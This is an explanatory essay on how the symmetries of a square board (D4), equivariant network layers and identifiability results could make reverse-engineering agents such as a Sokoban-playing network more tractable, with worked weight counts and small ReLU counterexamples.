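# Using symmetry and equivariance to make mechanistic interpretability of agents tractable

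## What do symmetry, equivariance and reverse-engineering an agent mean?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a neural network's weights and internal activations, what computation the network carries out. The network learns this computation in training rather than having it written by a programmer, and its many weights come with no explanation of what they do. Some networks are agents, which choose one action after another in a setting such as a game or maze and are trained to collect reward. A few agents appear to plan ahead although nobody programmed them to, and researchers would like to know how they do it.

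Symmetry might make agents easier to reverse-engineer, because many of the settings in which they act look the same after a simple transformation. A maze rotated by a quarter turn, for example, is still the same maze. If a network handles both orientations with matching machinery, an explanation of one should also explain the other with little extra work. But the machinery may not match. An agent can behave asymmetrically in a symmetric task, and even when its behaviour is symmetric, the machinery that produces it may not be.

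### The symmetries of a square

Eight movements put a square board back into its own outline. They are the rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and the reflections across the vertical axis, the horizontal axis and the two diagonals. Doing any two in succession has the same effect as one of the eight, and each can be undone by one of the eight. A set of transformations with these properties is called a group, and this one is called D4.

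D4 acts on both the contents of the board and the moves. A quarter turn clockwise sends up to right, right to down, down to left and left to up. Reflection across the vertical axis swaps left and right and leaves up and down unchanged. If you rotate a maze, you also have to rotate any written directions through it for them to stay correct.

An object's orbit is the set of everything the group can turn it into. Most board positions have an orbit of eight, but anything that is itself symmetric has a smaller one. For instance, a corner square can only land on one of the four corners. The 64 squares of an eight-by-eight board fall into ten orbits.

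Let f be any function of the board, such as one that a neural network computes, and write gx for the board x after the transformation g. The function is invariant if f(gx) = f(x) for every g in the group and every x. For example, a count of the pieces on the board is invariant. The function is equivariant if f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x), where ρ(g) is the known change to the output that matches the transformation g of the input. For outputs that are lists of numbers, Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, let ρ assign a matrix to each g so that combining two transformations corresponds to multiplying their matrices. If every ρ(g) is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, equivariance reduces to invariance.

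Suppose f gives the probabilities that an agent moves up, right, down and left, and that for some board these are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0). Rotating the board a quarter turn clockwise changes an equivariant agent's probabilities to (0, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1), because up becomes right, right becomes down, and so on. Here ρ(g) is the matrix that shifts every entry one place to the right and moves the last one to the front. Applying it four times restores the original list, just as four quarter turns restore the board.

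### When a task has a symmetry

The standard model of an agent's task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states s, actions a, a probability P(s,a,s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A policy's value function gives the expected total discounted reward from a given state onwards. A state-action value, or Q-value, gives the same expectation for a given state and first action.

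A transformation g is a symmetry of the MDP if, for all states and actions,

P(s,a,s′) = P(gs,ga,gs′) and r(s,a) = r(gs,ga).

The action has to change along with the state. One task in *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues, 2020) is balancing a pole on a cart. A pole falling to the right needs the mirror image of the response to a pole falling to the left, so pushing the cart in the same direction both times would be wrong in one case.

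*Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) gives a very small example, a two-by-two grid with the reward in one corner. With four squares and four moves, a learner that treats every case separately has 16 state-action values to estimate. If the goal is at the top right, reflection across the diagonal through it swaps the top left and bottom right corners, up and right, and down and left. Every state-action pair then has a mirror image with the same value, so only 8 values need to be estimated.

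| State and action | Mirror image | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| bottom left, up | bottom left, right | one step nearer the goal |
| bottom left, down | bottom left, left | bumps into the edge |
| bottom right, up | top left, right | reaches the goal |
| bottom right, left | top left, down | goes back to the bottom left |
| bottom right, right | top left, up | bumps into the edge |
| bottom right, down | top left, left | bumps into the edge |
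| top right, down | top right, left | leaves the goal |
| top right, up | top right, right | bumps into the edge |

A map that merges equivalent state-action pairs in this way, and so turns an MDP into a smaller equivalent one, is an MDP homomorphism. It reduces the grid from four states to three. A solver can find the best policy in the smaller MDP and then "lift" it, or translate it back into moves on the original grid, where it is still optimal. This reduction depends on relabelling actions. Bisimulation, an older way of shrinking MDPs, merges two states only if the same action has the same consequences in both. Halvagal and colleagues point out that it cannot shrink this grid, because moving up reaches the goal from the bottom right but bumps into the edge from the top left.

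Only two members of D4 are symmetries of this task, the diagonal reflection and the rotation by 0 degrees, which changes nothing. The other six move the goal to a different corner. If the state includes the goal's position, as it does for an agent that has to handle goals in all four corners, then all eight members are symmetries. The number of state-action values grows to 64, but there are still only 8 different ones to learn. A task's symmetries therefore depend on what the state includes.

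### Taking an agent apart

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) holds that understanding a network's mechanisms should let someone predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical aim, such as controlling it more precisely. The paper divides reverse engineering into decomposing the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing whether the descriptions are right.

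A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features instead of treating each neuron as a separate part. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions in activation space that correspond to interpretable concepts. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, though it can coincide with a single neuron. A circuit is a set of features, together with the weights between them, that jointly perform some computation. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines circuits more briefly as "features linked by weights".

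Another approach starts with a concept that the researcher thinks the network might use. The researcher trains a probe, a simple classifier, to read that concept off the activations. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that solves box-pushing puzzles. One of their concepts was the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a given square, with "never" as a fifth possible answer. For each answer, the probe learns a list of weights, multiplies them by the activations at that square and adds up the results to get a score. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw picture of the board. If that probe did equally well, the first probe's accuracy would not show that the network had worked out the concept for itself.

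Even a good probe only establishes a correlation, because the network may not use the information the probe finds in its activations. Researchers therefore follow up with a causal intervention, in which they change an activation or a weight and see whether the behaviour changes as their explanation predicts. Bush and colleagues added the probe's weights for a chosen answer to the activations at a square and checked whether the agent took the corresponding route. A successful intervention can show that the network uses a concept, but it doesn't explain the algorithm that uses it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) criticises much of the earlier research on networks that solve mazes or play Othello and chess for finding concepts without explaining the algorithm.

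In reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward, "planning" usually implies that the agent consults an explicit model of the world before it acts. Bush and colleagues drop that requirement. Under their definition, an agent must form plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence what it does. A circuit that does all three is a planning circuit. A network that had only memorised a good move for each familiar position would not meet this definition, even if it played well.

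The puzzle was a version of Sokoban in which an agent moves up, down, left or right around the walls of an eight-by-eight grid and has to push four boxes onto four target squares. Stepping into a box pushes it one square further, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The agent can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

That last rule is why the game is popular in research on planning. The game is also a clear example of D4 symmetry, because walls, boxes and targets are all part of the state, and no rule or reward depends on how the board is rotated or reflected.

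### The world, the behaviour and the parts

An agent in a symmetric world need not behave symmetrically. In the two-by-two grid, up and right are equally good moves from the bottom left square. The diagonal reflection leaves that square in place and swaps the two moves, so an equivariant policy has to give them equal probability. An agent that always picks the same move there is not equivariant, but it reaches the goal just as fast. When van der Pol and colleagues lift a policy from the small MDP to the large one, the result is symmetric because they choose to split the probability evenly. They note that other ways of lifting exist.

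A network can behave symmetrically without having symmetric parts. Bökman and Kahl construct a tiny network with two inputs and one hidden neuron that depends only on the first input. The next layer multiplies that neuron's output by zero, so the network's output is always zero and therefore invariant to swapping the inputs, yet it has no matching neuron for the second input. Setting one more weight to zero repairs this toy example, but their other example is harder to dismiss. If an important visual feature occurs in several orientations in every image, a network can detect it in only one orientation and still give invariant answers on all the images it receives.

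A theorem in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) limits such mismatches. It shows that if a network as a whole is equivariant, then so is each of its layers, leaving aside neurons that contribute nothing. The proof assumes identifiability, meaning that two settings of the weights that compute the same function can differ only by a reshuffling of the hidden layers, such as a change in the order of the neurons. Mathematicians have established this for some kinds of network, but it remains open for deep networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through. The theorem also does not cover the skip connections that most modern networks contain.

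The small experiments in the same paper show why the assumption matters. The networks learned to reproduce photographs, with a penalty in the second half of training for treating an image and its mirror image differently. Shahverdi and colleagues then measured the first layer's equivariance error, which is the mismatch that remains after the best linear correction, relative to the size of the activations. The error was 0.029 with tanh neurons, where many of the filters had a visible mirrored twin, and 0.40 with GELU neurons. GELU neurons can work in pairs that pass a signal through unchanged, so the network could respect the mirror symmetry without storing mirrored copies of its filters. Part of the symmetry appeared only one linear layer later, where the error fell to 0.11, so looking for twins in the first layer alone would have led to the wrong conclusion.

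Agents that behave alike can also differ internally. Halvagal and colleagues trained two networks to solve the same maze, using the same architecture up to the output layer but different learning algorithms. One network learned similar representations for symmetric states of the maze, while the other grouped states by which action was best, and its representations barely reflected the symmetry. Both solved the maze, so an observer could not have told them apart by their success at the task.

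If every layer of a network is equivariant, the whole network is too, though the converse can fail. Designers therefore impose symmetry by restricting each layer to be equivariant whatever its weights. Symmetry learned from training alone is usually approximate, and researchers have to look for it.

### What "tractable" means

Symmetry could make reverse engineering more tractable by leaving fewer distinct parts to explain. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes ten neurons in an image classifier that detect the same kind of curve at ten different orientations. The paper compares this to a program with the same function pasted in many places, which a reader needs to understand only once. Someone who understands one of the neurons only has to check that the other nine match it. This shortens the description of the network, but someone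 still has to work out what the first neuron does, because knowing that the ten are rotated copies of each other doesn't show that they detect curves.

An architecture that fixes which neurons are copies of which also removes the need to search for those copies. In an ordinary network the copies are unlabeled, and Olah and colleagues report that finding the families took them a good deal of poring over neurons. When training produced the copies, the search may take much of the effort that the template saves.

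The remaining sense of "tractable" concerns testing. An explanation is more useful if it predicts the results of interventions or can be verified in another way, and symmetry supplies extra predictions to test. Suppose that changing certain activations makes a Sokoban agent push a box to the right. If the network has matching mechanisms for every orientation, the corresponding change on a board turned a quarter clockwise should make it push the box down, and the rest of D4 gives six more versions of the test. Bush and colleagues built their test set along these lines, with 25 hand-made levels of each of two types and eight rotated or reflected versions of every level. Eight unrelated mechanisms could still produce success on all eight versions, so the weights need checking too. A failure on one version is also informative, because, as Olah and colleagues warn, one unit in a family may have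 slightly different wiring or a small exception that an analyst who studied only the template would miss.

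## How much of the work of explaining a network can symmetry remove?

D4 has eight members, so one template can stand for at most eight copies, shortening the list of things to explain by up to a factor of eight. The actual factor is usually a little lower. This reduction also requires the network's parts to be symmetric, which symmetric behaviour doesn't guarantee.

### One function, many copies

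The argument that symmetry saves interpretability researchers work goes back to 2020, when Olah and colleagues described families of transformed neurons in InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies images. Each layer of the network holds a stack of grids called channels, and the numbers in a channel measure how strongly one feature appears at each place in the image. The network computes a channel by sliding a small grid of weights, called a kernel, over each channel of the layer below and adding up the results. It uses the same kernels at every position, so a whole channel can count as one neuron.

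The comparison with a function repeated in a program only holds if the ten curve detectors are copies of one another. At each position the detectors produce a list of ten numbers, and if they are copies, rotating the image by a tenth of a full turn should move every number one place along the list. Researchers can test this by rotating images that activate one detector and checking whether the others respond in turn.

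The families differ in size and kind. Line detectors are unchanged by a half turn, because a line looks the same upside down, and some texture detectors are unchanged by a quarter turn. Color contrast detectors respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other, so a half turn has the same effect as swapping the two hues. Rotated copies are common in the early layers but rarer in the middle layers, where mirrored pairs, such as detectors for dog snouts pointing left and right, take their place.

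Some families fit the mathematics badly. A few are missing a copy. Others consist of variants that no group connects, such as short-snouted and long-snouted versions of the same dog head. The program analogy still helps with these, but an analyst can't derive one member from another by applying a transformation.

### How families connect

The weights are copied too. If a transformation turns neuron a into neuron Ta and neuron b into neuron Tb, then the weight from a to b should equal the weight from Ta to Tb. Olah and colleagues found this approximately true in three kinds of circuit.

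A circuit can turn invariant features into equivariant ones. InceptionV1 has detectors for places where a high-frequency pattern on one side meets a low-frequency pattern on the other. Their inputs are two combinations of neurons, one for high frequencies and one for low, neither of which depends on orientation. Each detector has positive weights for high frequencies on one side and for low frequencies on the other, and this pattern of weights rotates from one detector to the next.

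In the reverse case, equivariant features feed into an invariant one. Several detectors for a boundary between green and purple, each at a different orientation, combine into a detector for green surrounded by purple, which has no orientation. The weights again rotate from one boundary detector to the next, but these detectors are now the inputs rather than the outputs.

When both ends of the connection have orientations, the weights depend on the angle between them. Olah and colleagues illustrated this with early curve detectors that feed later ones, using four orientations a quarter turn apart. Each early detector excites the later detector with the same orientation and inhibits the one with the opposite orientation, and the spatial pattern of the weights rotates with the detectors. They chose these four because their weights were unusually clean, so the example doesn't show how common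 the pattern is.

With four copies, the first two circuits each contain four kernels for every partner feature, and an analyst needs to study only one of the four. The curve circuit contains sixteen kernels, one for each pair of an early and a later detector. The analyst needs four templates for these: one for matching orientations, one for opposite orientations, and two for quarter turns, one in each direction.

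### Counting the weights

The same count works for a network that plays on a board. Suppose one layer has four channels that stand for up, right, down and left, somewhat like the direction channels in the Sokoban network, and that each feeds all four direction channels of the next layer through a 3×3 kernel. The number of weights is

4 × 4 × 9 = 144.

Under rotations alone, only 36 of the 144 weights are free. The "up" channel in the second layer has four incoming kernels, with 36 weights in total. A quarter turn clockwise changes up to right, so the kernels leading to "right" must be the kernels leading to "up", each turned clockwise and with its input relabelled. For example, the kernel from left to up becomes the kernel from up to right. Two more quarter turns give the kernels for "down" and "left".

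The reflections impose further conditions on those 36. Reflection across the vertical axis leaves "up" where it is, with these consequences:

- The kernel from up to up must be its own mirror image. Its left and right columns are equal, which leaves 6 free weights out of 9.
- The kernel from down to up must also be its own mirror image, which leaves another 6.
- The kernels from left to up and from right to up must be mirror images of each other, so their 18 weights reduce to 9.

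That makes 6 + 6 + 9 = 21 free weights.

Burnside's lemma, from group theory, gives the same answer without picking out a channel. The number of orbits equals the number of items that a transformation leaves in place, averaged over all members of the group. A transformation leaves a weight in place only if it leaves the weight's input channel, output channel and kernel position unchanged.

| Transformation | Channels left in place | Kernel positions left in place | Weights left in place |
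|---|---|---|---|
| rotation by 0 degrees | all 4 | 9 | 4 × 4 × 9 = 144 |
| rotation by 90, 180 or 270 degrees | none | 1 | 0 |
| reflection across the vertical axis | up and down | 3 | 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 |
| reflection across the horizontal axis | left and right | 3 | 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 |
| reflection across either diagonal | none | 3 | 0 |

The average over all eight transformations is (144 + 12 + 12)/8 = 21.

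The saving is a factor of about 6.9 instead of 8 because 24 of the weights are each unchanged by one of the reflections. Those 24 form 6 orbits of four, and the other 120 form 15 orbits of eight.

A network could get the full factor of eight by having eight channels in each layer, one for each member of D4, so that only the rotation by 0 degrees left any channel in place. But a larger saving factor doesn't have to mean less work, because this network would start with 8 × 8 × 9 = 576 weights and finish with 72, more than three times as many as the four-channel network does.

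Architectures that use group convolutions impose this rule on the weights from the start. Bökman and Kahl trained an ordinary image classifier with 9.23 million parameters and a version with left-right mirror symmetry imposed on every layer, which had 4.61 million. This is a reduction by a factor of two, the size of the group. When they imposed the symmetry only on the first two convolutional layers, the count fell only to 9.19 million. Olah and colleagues saw the most rotated copies in early layers, but those layers hold a tiny share of this classifier's weights.

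### Why translation saves more

Translation, the symmetry that convolutional networks already have, reduces the number of weights much more than D4 does. On a ten-by-ten grid, a network with no shared weights would need a separate set of 144 weights for each of the 100 squares, or 14,400 if we ignore the edges. Convolution uses the same 144 weights at every square, which is 100 times fewer. D4 then reduces the 144 to 21, about 7 times fewer.

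Olah and colleagues call translation symmetry one of the biggest and least discussed advantages they have over neuroscientists. A biological visual system may contain tens of thousands of copies of a feature detector at different positions, while a convolutional network has one neuron to study. Anyone who interprets a convolutional network already has this advantage, so for a board game the remaining gain from symmetry is the factor of seven or eight.

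A finite group can reduce the number of independent weights by at most a factor of its own size, because an orbit contains at most one item for each member of the group. D4 has eight members, so a network with N weights still has at least N/8 independent ones under D4 symmetry, and a network eight times larger has at least N. Olah and colleagues hoped that the right architecture might make early vision ten times simpler to understand. That is conceivable for features that come in many rotations, sizes and hues at once, but D4 alone can't achieve it.

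Symmetry also reduces the effort of explaining a network by less than it reduces the number of weights. Suppose it takes eight hours to explain one channel from scratch and one hour to check that another channel is a copy of it. Eight channels then take 15 hours instead of 64, which is a little over four times faster, not counting the time needed to find the family. The template is no easier to explain, because reducing 144 weights to 21 doesn't reveal what the "up" channel represents.

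### A network with sixteen rotations built in

To see whether imposed symmetry leads to the same features as ordinary training, Olah and colleagues trained a network loosely modelled on InceptionV1. They forced half of its neurons to come in sixteen rotated copies and the other half to be invariant to rotation. In one layer, they found counterparts of several feature families from InceptionV1, including detectors for curves, object boundaries and fur direction.

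They reasonably count this as a successful prediction. If the researchers had only imagined the families in InceptionV1, the same families would have been unlikely to turn up again in a different architecture. But nobody analyzed both networks and compared the effort, so the experiment did not test whether the new network was easier to explain.

The network also had what Olah and colleagues call "abysmal" accuracy, which they put down to a lack of tuning. The experiment doesn't show whether the symmetry itself also lowered accuracy. Bökman and Kahl tested a much smaller symmetry group and found that their mirror-symmetric classifier was only slightly less accurate than the ordinary one. It classified 89.9% of test images correctly, compared with 90.1%, and had half as many parameters.

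Imposing symmetry can also make a network more redundant. The first layer of Bökman and Kahl's symmetric classifier had to store every filter with its mirror image, even when the two were identical, as with a filter that responds only to green. An ordinary network can store such a filter once.

### When the layers don't share the symmetry

All of this assumes that the layers of an equivariant network are equivariant too. Bökman and Kahl prove that if A and B are invertible matrices and ReLU(Ax) = B ReLU(x) for every x, then A equals B, and A can only reorder the neurons and multiply them by positive numbers. So in a ReLU network with equivariant layers, transforming the input either swaps neurons or leaves them in place, up to a change of scale, and neurons that are swapped are copies of each other up to the transformation and a change of scale.

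The earlier example of an invariant network with asymmetric parts had an idle neuron. A slightly larger network shows that the problem can arise when every neuron is needed. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, studies networks with one hidden layer, and removing the constants from one of the examples there gives

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(−x₂).

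This function is invariant under a half turn, which changes the sign of both inputs. ReLU(t) equals (t + |t|)/2, and the terms without absolute values add up to zero because x₁ + x₂ − x₁ − x₂ = 0. This leaves half the sum of |x₁ + x₂|, |x₁| and |x₂|, none of which changes when both inputs change sign.

The hidden layer doesn't share this symmetry:

| Input | Three hidden neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|
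| (2, 0) | 2, 0, 0 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 2, 0, 0 | 2 |
| (−2, 0), the half turn of (2, 0) | 0, 2, 0 | 2 |
| (−1, −1), the half turn of (1, 1) | 0, 1, 1 | 2 |

The inputs (2, 0) and (1, 1) produce identical hidden activations, but after a half turn the two inputs produce activations that differ from each other. So no rule can convert an input's activations into those of its rotated version.

The network also can't be simplified by removing a neuron, because the slope of f changes along three different lines and each neuron in a single hidden layer can account for only one of them. A version with equivariant layers exists, but it needs six neurons, the original three plus one facing the opposite way for each. An analyst who expected the half turn to swap the original three neurons would look for matching neurons that the three-neuron network doesn't have.

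Any network of this form, with no constants and any number of neurons, is invariant under a half turn if its neurons' input weights, each multiplied by that neuron's output weight, add up to zero. The neurons don't have to come in opposite pairs to meet this condition, so the example isn't unusual.

A transformation that leaves the function unchanged must map each line where the slope changes to another such line. Symmetry therefore constrains where the lines are, but it may not determine which side of a line each neuron responds to, so a search for copies should allow for neurons that respond on the opposite side.

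Asymmetry can even be an advantage when a network has few neurons. Bökman and Kahl consider a network with a single hidden neuron that has to approximate |x|, where positive and negative inputs are equally common. If its layers must be equivariant, the best it can do is output zero everywhere. The asymmetric network ReLU(x) is correct for every positive input, so its average error is half that of the equivariant network.

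### What training tends to produce

Bökman and Kahl conjecture that if mirrored images are as common as the originals, most convolutional networks produced by standard training are close to networks in which every layer is built to be equivariant to mirroring.

The reasoning starts from an earlier conjecture by Entezari and colleagues that two networks with the same architecture and training data may look different only because their neurons are in a different order. If so, reordering one network's neurons to match the other's and then averaging the weights should give a network that performs about as well as either.

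If a second network starts with mirrored copies of the first network's filters and sees mirrored images throughout training, it will end up as an exact mirror image of the first. The two networks are equally likely to arise. If the earlier conjecture is right, reordering the first network's neurons should turn it into something close to the second. Mirroring the filters would then have nearly the same effect as reordering them, which is the rule that equivariant layers obey. The argument also assumes that the reordering swaps neurons in pairs, and Bökman and Kahl acknowledge that near-duplicate filters can make this assumption fail.

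They tested the idea by averaging each network with a reordered copy of its own mirror image and measuring how much accuracy it lost. If the layers were perfectly equivariant, the loss would be zero. They also measured how much the outputs changed when the input was a mirrored image. These are the averages for classifiers of small photographs:

| Network | Change in output for mirrored images | Accuracy lost in averaging |
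|---|---|---|
| ordinary, no mirrored images in training | 0.41 | 5.0% |
| ordinary, mirrored images in training | 0.28 | 4.0% |
| ordinary, with a penalty for unequal outputs | 0.06 | 0.2% |
| symmetry imposed on every layer | almost 0 | 0.1% |

The last row isn't exactly zero because the method for matching neurons makes mistakes. For comparison, averaging two separately trained ordinary networks cost 5.1%.

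Although the penalty applied only to the outputs, it brought the layers very close to equivariance. This is good evidence that symmetric behaviour tends to go with symmetric parts. The support for the conjecture itself is weaker, because the conjecture concerns networks trained with mirrored images but no penalty. On these small photographs, such networks lost 4.0%, not much less than two unrelated networks.

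Larger classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, did better. Averaging them with their mirror images lowered accuracy by 2.9 or 4.4 percentage points, depending on the training recipe, compared with 20 points for unrelated networks in earlier research.

But similar behaviour did not guarantee similar layers. A network that learned its features without labels, with a method called DINO, changed its outputs less for mirrored images than the classifier from the older recipe did (0.17 against 0.23). Yet it lost 16.6% of its accuracy in averaging, while the classifier lost 3.8%. Part of that gap may come from poorly matched neurons, since Bökman and Kahl searched only for reorderings, not rescalings. Even so, fairly invariant outputs are not enough to infer that a network's layers are equivariant.

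### The 2026 theorem

Shahverdi and colleagues study the problem through the weights and don't discuss training. Their theorem requires the network to be exactly equivariant and its weights to be identifiable, meaning that the function the network computes determines them up to a reshuffling within the hidden layers. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, notes that identifiability also matters for interpreting and comparing trained networks more generally.

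The proof is short enough to follow in outline:

1. Take a transformation g, such as a quarter turn, and build a second network from the first. Change the first layer so that it undoes g on the input, and the last layer so that it applies g to the output.
2. The second network computes g f(g⁻¹x). Since f is equivariant, this is equal to f(x), so both networks compute the same function.
3. By identifiability, the two sets of weights differ only by a reshuffling of the hidden layers, and only one reshuffling will do.
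4. That reshuffling is how g acts on the hidden layers. Because it is unique, the reshufflings for different transformations combine in the same way as the transformations themselves, and every layer is equivariant under them.

The network with three neurons fails at step 3. Undoing the half turn gives neurons that read −x₁ − x₂, x₁ and x₂. They compute the same function as before, but no reordering or positive rescaling turns the old neurons into these.

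The cause is the identity ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, which lets a pair of neurons pass a signal through unchanged. Ramakrishnan proves that for one hidden layer, apart from routine changes such as reordering and rescaling, this identity accounts for every way to change the weights without changing the function. Shahverdi and colleagues cite the same identity as an obstacle for ReLU networks and suggest that the theory may need to allow a larger set of reshufflings for these networks.

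Deeper ReLU networks have further ambiguities. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2026) translates networks into formulas of a logic in which statements can be partly true. Leaving aside degenerate cases, it proves that two networks compute the same function on inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when the rules of the logic can turn one formula into the other. Some of these rewritings involve three or more layers at once, which never happens with tanh neurons. Equivalent networks can also differ in depth. For example, ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) uses two hidden layers to compute what ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) computes with one.

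Grillo and Montúfar (2026) show in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has identifiable weights that remain identifiable under small changes. They also construct regions where the weights aren't identifiable even though no smaller version of the network could compute the same function. Removing superfluous neurons therefore doesn't always make the weights identifiable.

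Equivariant networks may have extra ambiguities even if typical ReLU networks don't. In the board example, D4 leaves only 21 free weights out of 144, so symmetric settings make up almost none of the possible settings, and a region of identifiable weights may not include any of them. The network with three neurons is an example. Ramakrishnan shows that, for one hidden layer, weights with only the routine ambiguities lie arbitrarily close to any given weights, but moving to them would generally break the half-turn symmetry as well.

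### What "some parameter choice" leaves open

Shahverdi and colleagues state that there exists a setting of the weights that computes the same function with equivariant layers, but an analyst has to work with the weights that training produced.

Sometimes the difference is harmless. If only an idle neuron breaks the symmetry, a researcher could spot and remove it without much trouble.

Other networks need more extensive rewriting. The function |x| is invariant to changing the sign of x, and as Bökman and Kahl note, two neurons that swap places can compute it: ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). So can

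2 ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(−x − 1) + 1,

where the last three terms add up to −x. At x = 1 its hidden neurons have the values 1, 2 and 0, and at x = −1 all three are zero. No swapping or rescaling of neurons leads from the first list to the second.

Someone could replace this network with the symmetric one and explain that instead, and the explanation would predict every output correctly. But it wouldn't predict what happens when a researcher changes one of the three original activations, which is the usual way to test an interpretability explanation. Rewriting a network to make it symmetric can therefore help predict its behaviour without explaining its mechanism.

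The theorem also doesn't determine how the transformations act on the hidden layers. They might swap neurons in families of eight, in which case the templates save a lot of work because an analyst can skip the copies. They might instead leave every neuron in place because each one is symmetric by itself, and then there are no copies to skip. The network is equivariant in every layer in both cases.

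Real networks are also only approximately equivariant, whereas the theorem assumes exact symmetry and gives no bound for approximate symmetry. Shahverdi and colleagues' experiments suggest that the pattern often holds anyway. They tested classifiers as well as networks that reproduced photographs. For comparison, they used upside-down images, for which the networks had no symmetry training. In a classifier with tanh neurons, the first layer's equivariance error was 0.077 for left-right mirroring and 0.48 for upside-down images. With GELU neurons, the errors were 0.19 and 0.56, and the left-right error fell to 0.064 one linear layer later.

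In the same experiments, some filters in the tanh networks had a mirrored copy with all its signs reversed, which a search for plain mirror images would miss. A small network had eight attention heads, the units that determine which parts of the image to combine. Mirroring the image made two of these heads swap roles, while most of the others kept their roles and mirrored their patterns.

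## How is symmetry built into an agent that plans?

An analyst has to check whether an ordinary network's layers became symmetric during training. Designers can save the analyst that work by building the symmetry in. *Equivariant MuZero* (Deac, Weber and Papamakarios, 2023) distinguishes three ways to make a model equivariant: training it on transformed copies of the data, turning every input to a standard orientation, and using an architecture that is equivariant whatever its weights.

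### Methods that leave the layers free

Data augmentation trains the network on all eight rotations and reflections of each Sokoban board, with the moves relabelled to match. It works with any architecture, but it only makes the network approximately equivariant. Someone interpreting the network knows in advance only that the training data were symmetric, and has to measure everything else. Symmetric data may imply little about the network's parts, since Bökman and Kahl's small classifiers lost almost as much accuracy when averaged as unrelated networks did.

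The standard-orientation method wraps the network in a simple program. The program rotates or reflects each board so that, for example, the agent is always in the same triangular eighth of it. The network picks a move, and the program reverses the rotation or reflection on that move. The whole system is then exactly equivariant, except when two orientations fit the rule equally well, as when the agent stands on a diagonal.

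Someone interpreting such a system can study its behaviour in one orientation and infer its behaviour in the other seven. But the rule doesn't constrain the network itself. Even on a board in standard orientation, boxes need pushing in all four directions, and the network may have learned four unrelated mechanisms for this. Memory is also a problem, because one step across a diagonal changes the standard orientation. Any plan stored in the activations then describes the board in its previous orientation, unless the program turns the activations too. Deac and colleagues add that many kinds of data have no suitable standard orientation.

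### Group convolution

An ordinary convolution slides a filter across the board without turning it. A filter that responds to a wall directly above a square stops responding when a quarter turn moves that wall to the right. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, solved this by rotating and reflecting the filter as well as sliding it. Their first layer computes

[f ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ_y Σ_k f_k(y) ψ_k(g⁻¹y).

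Here f_k(y) is the number in input channel k at square y, ψ is the filter, and g places the filter by applying one of the eight members of D4 and then a shift. The formula finds the weight for square y by undoing this placement and looking up the weight in the original filter.

With the four rotations alone, the procedure goes like this:

1. Make four copies of the filter, one for each rotation. If the original responds to a wall above, the others respond to a wall on the right, below and on the left.
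2. Slide each copy across the board. This produces four grids of numbers.
3. Give each filter in the next layer one kernel for each of the four grids. One such filter might combine "wall above" with "wall on the left" and so detect a corner.
4. Copy this filter four times as well. Each quarter turn rotates its kernels and also moves each kernel on to the next grid, so the next copy combines "wall on the right" with "wall above".

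A network for Sokoban, where a box in a corner is stuck, could therefore learn to detect one kind of corner and recognize the other three without learning a separate detector for each.

From the second layer on, the input also has an orientation, so the sum runs over placements h instead of squares:

[f ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ_h Σ_k f_k(h) ψ_k(g⁻¹h).

The layer is equivariant because the weight depends only on g⁻¹h, the position and orientation of h relative to g. If a transformation u acts on the input, f(h) becomes f(u⁻¹h). Substituting h = uh′ turns the sum into Σ f(h′) ψ((u⁻¹g)⁻¹h′), which is the old output at u⁻¹g, so the output values move but don't change. Applying ReLU to each value separately preserves equivariance, as does adding a constant that is the same for all copies of a filter.

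Someone interpreting this network knows which channels are copies of each other without having to search for them. *Exploiting Learned Symmetries in Group Equivariant Convolutions* (2021) describes the usual storage format, an array with a separate index for the group. That index has one value at the input. In later layers it has four values for rotations, or eight if the group includes reflections.

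### Steerable convolution

A group convolution for D4 stores every feature in eight versions. Steerable convolution lets the designer choose how the channels change when the board turns. *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs* (2019) gives the condition that the kernel k must meet:

k(gx) = ρ_out(g) k(x) ρ_in(g⁻¹).

Here x is a position in the kernel, and k(x) is the matrix of weights from every input channel to every output channel at that position. The matrices ρ_in and ρ_out describe what a transformation does to the input and output channels. In words, the weights at a rotated position are the original weights with the channels relabelled.

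The four direction channels with 21 free weights are an example. Their matrices permute up, right, down and left. Group convolution is another special case, whose channels correspond to the members of the group. *E(2)-Equivariant Graph Planning for Navigation* (2023) explains this equivalence for shifts and quarter turns.

A designer could also store a direction in two channels, as a horizontal part x and a vertical part y. A quarter turn clockwise changes (x, y) to (y, −x). Using two channels takes less space, but ReLU would set the negative numbers to zero, so the network needs a different nonlinearity. Bökman and Kahl's theorem about ReLU layers also implies this.

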